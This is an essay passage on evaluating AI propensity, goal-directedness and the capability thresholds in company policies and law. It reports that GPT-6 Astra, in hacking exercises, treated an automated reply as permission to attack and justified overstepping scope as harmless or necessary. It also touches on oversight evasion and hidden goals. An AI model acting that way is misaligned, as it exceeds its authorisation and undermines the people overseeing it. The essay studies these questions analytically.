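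OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. This finding and AISI's could both be correct, although they seem to conflict. Propensity, like competence, depends on the conditions, so a model might usually stay within its limits better than its predecessor and still overstep them more often in hacking exercises with unclear rules. Someone deciding whether to let a model test a hospital's network should give more weight to AISI's result, while OpenAI's might be a better guide to office work.

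### Whether propensity requires real goals

Testers can measure propensity by counting what a system does, without deciding whether it wants anything. But they can't test every situation, and knowing what the system was aiming at would help them predict what it would do in the others.

According to Constantin, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as permission even after noting that no human had written the reply. It justified attacks on the grounds that they would do no harm, that no rule forbade them, or that it had no other way to finish the task. If a person did this, we would say they wanted to finish the task and were looking for an excuse, but Searle would deny that a program could have such a motive.

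Dennett answered that we can treat a thing as having goals whenever this helps us predict it. He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing, such as a chess computer, will do. From the physical stance, someone would calculate what every electrical signal will do. From the design stance, they would assume that the computer works as its makers intended and consult the program. From the intentional stance, they would suppose that it wants to win and knows the rules, then work out what a sensible player would do. The intentional stance is usually the only practical one for the computer's opponent.

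On this view, it may seem too easy for something to have goals. Dennett considered a lectern, which someone could describe as wanting to stay where it is. The description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but anybody could predict that from its weight. Attributing a goal to the chess computer, however, allows predictions that would otherwise be almost impossible. Dennett thought that having beliefs and desires was just being predictable in this way. Searle disagreed, but an assessor can use the method without taking a side.

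MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turned this idea into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Roughly, they ask how much better someone can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal, with some mistakes, than by guessing at random. Suppose a cleaning robot has to choose between two doors, and its charger is behind one of them. If it picks the charger's door 80% of the time, the improvement is

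0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits.

A robot that always picked that door would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0.

A robot with a bent wheel that always veered left would also score 1 bit if the charger were on the left. Testers could catch this by moving the charger. A harder problem is that every behaviour fits some goal. The broken robot, for example, behaves exactly as if it wanted to turn left. The score is therefore useful only for comparing goals that somebody has a reason to consider, and it can miss a goal that a system hides during the test.

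In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) tested how fully models use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given. They measured how well each model did the separate parts of a task, such as estimating the heights of blocks, and calculated from this how well it should do the whole task. Most models fell short, and encouraging them to try harder helped only moderately. The experiment shows that researchers can measure the use of an ability separately from the ability itself. It doesn't show what goals a model would pursue if nobody gave it one, and the models tested are now old.

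Testers could apply the same approach to GPT-6 Astra. One hypothesis is that it aims to finish the task and treats rules as obstacles. Another is that it aims to do what the testers want but misjudges what they would allow. If it asked for permission and a human clearly refused, the first hypothesis predicts that it would often look for a way round the refusal, while the second predicts that it would nearly always stop. The result would help predict its behaviour in a bank or a hospital, whether or not it has goals in Searle's sense.

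### Thresholds in company policies and law

Companies and lawmakers have had to write rules before philosophers agree. The three companies with the leading models each publish a policy that links certain capabilities to stronger safeguards. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and California passed SB 53 in 2025. The companies revise their policies often, so the table quotes the 2025 versions.

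| Source | Wording | What remains vague |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on "Critical" cyber capability | novel attacks "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal" | How well protected a "hardened" target must be |
| Anthropic, on AI research | able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | Whether a system qualifies if it still needs occasional help |
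| Google DeepMind, on manipulation | able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings | How large a change is "substantial" |
| EU AI Act, on "high-impact capabilities" | "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" | Which capabilities count, and how many models are "most advanced" |
| SB 53, on catastrophic risk | "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing certain weapons | Which expert, and how much help |

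None of them defines intelligence. The EU and California define "AI system" and "artificial intelligence model" as machines that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, with some autonomy. A critic could complain that "infer" is as unclear as "reason". Google DeepMind comes closest to using the disputed vocabulary, with a threshold for "instrumental reasoning". It explains this as the ability to work out and use details of the system's own situation and to get round basic oversight, and testers can look for both.

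The remaining vague terms are mostly about degree, but they can still decide a case. AISI concluded that its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. That conclusion assumes that a network can be a hardened target even when no security team is defending it. Someone who thinks "hardened" requires active defenders could accept every result and still reject the rating. More tests with defenders would help resolve this, but a theory of intelligence wouldn't.

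The companies treat competence as a trigger for further checks, not as the whole of the risk. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" but still released it, with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. According to Thesis9, only approved security users can get the version that refuses fewer requests, and OpenAI monitors them. This implies that the remaining risk depends on how well the safeguards work. AISI ran its test with the safeguards off, so the results don't show whether they work well enough.

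It makes sense to test competence first, because a clever prompt might make a system dangerous if it merely refuses to carry out an attack, but not if it can't carry one out under any conditions. But a threshold based only on competence could miss a mediocre system that controls something important. The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 partly addresses this, because its sabotage threshold depends on how much people rely on a system and what sensitive things it can access, as well as what it can do.

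The EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities has a different weakness, because it compares models with one another rather than with a level of danger. The most advanced models would meet it even if they were harmless, and an older model could stop meeting it as newer ones improved, without becoming any safer. To make the rule workable, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act isn't only about competence, because the European Commission can also consider how many people and businesses use a model.

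SB 53 also starts from computing power, covering models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger, since better methods can produce the same abilities with less of it. The law is more precise about the harm. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law leaves large developers to choose and publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

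California's SB 53 also accounts for machines that may have no intentions. The incidents it covers include acts that a machine commits without meaningful human oversight and that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed them. Nobody has to prove that the machine wanted to kill or steal. But a court might still have to decide what a human who acted like the machine would have intended. It would then be judging the machine's aims from its behavior, which is something like Dennett's intentional stance.
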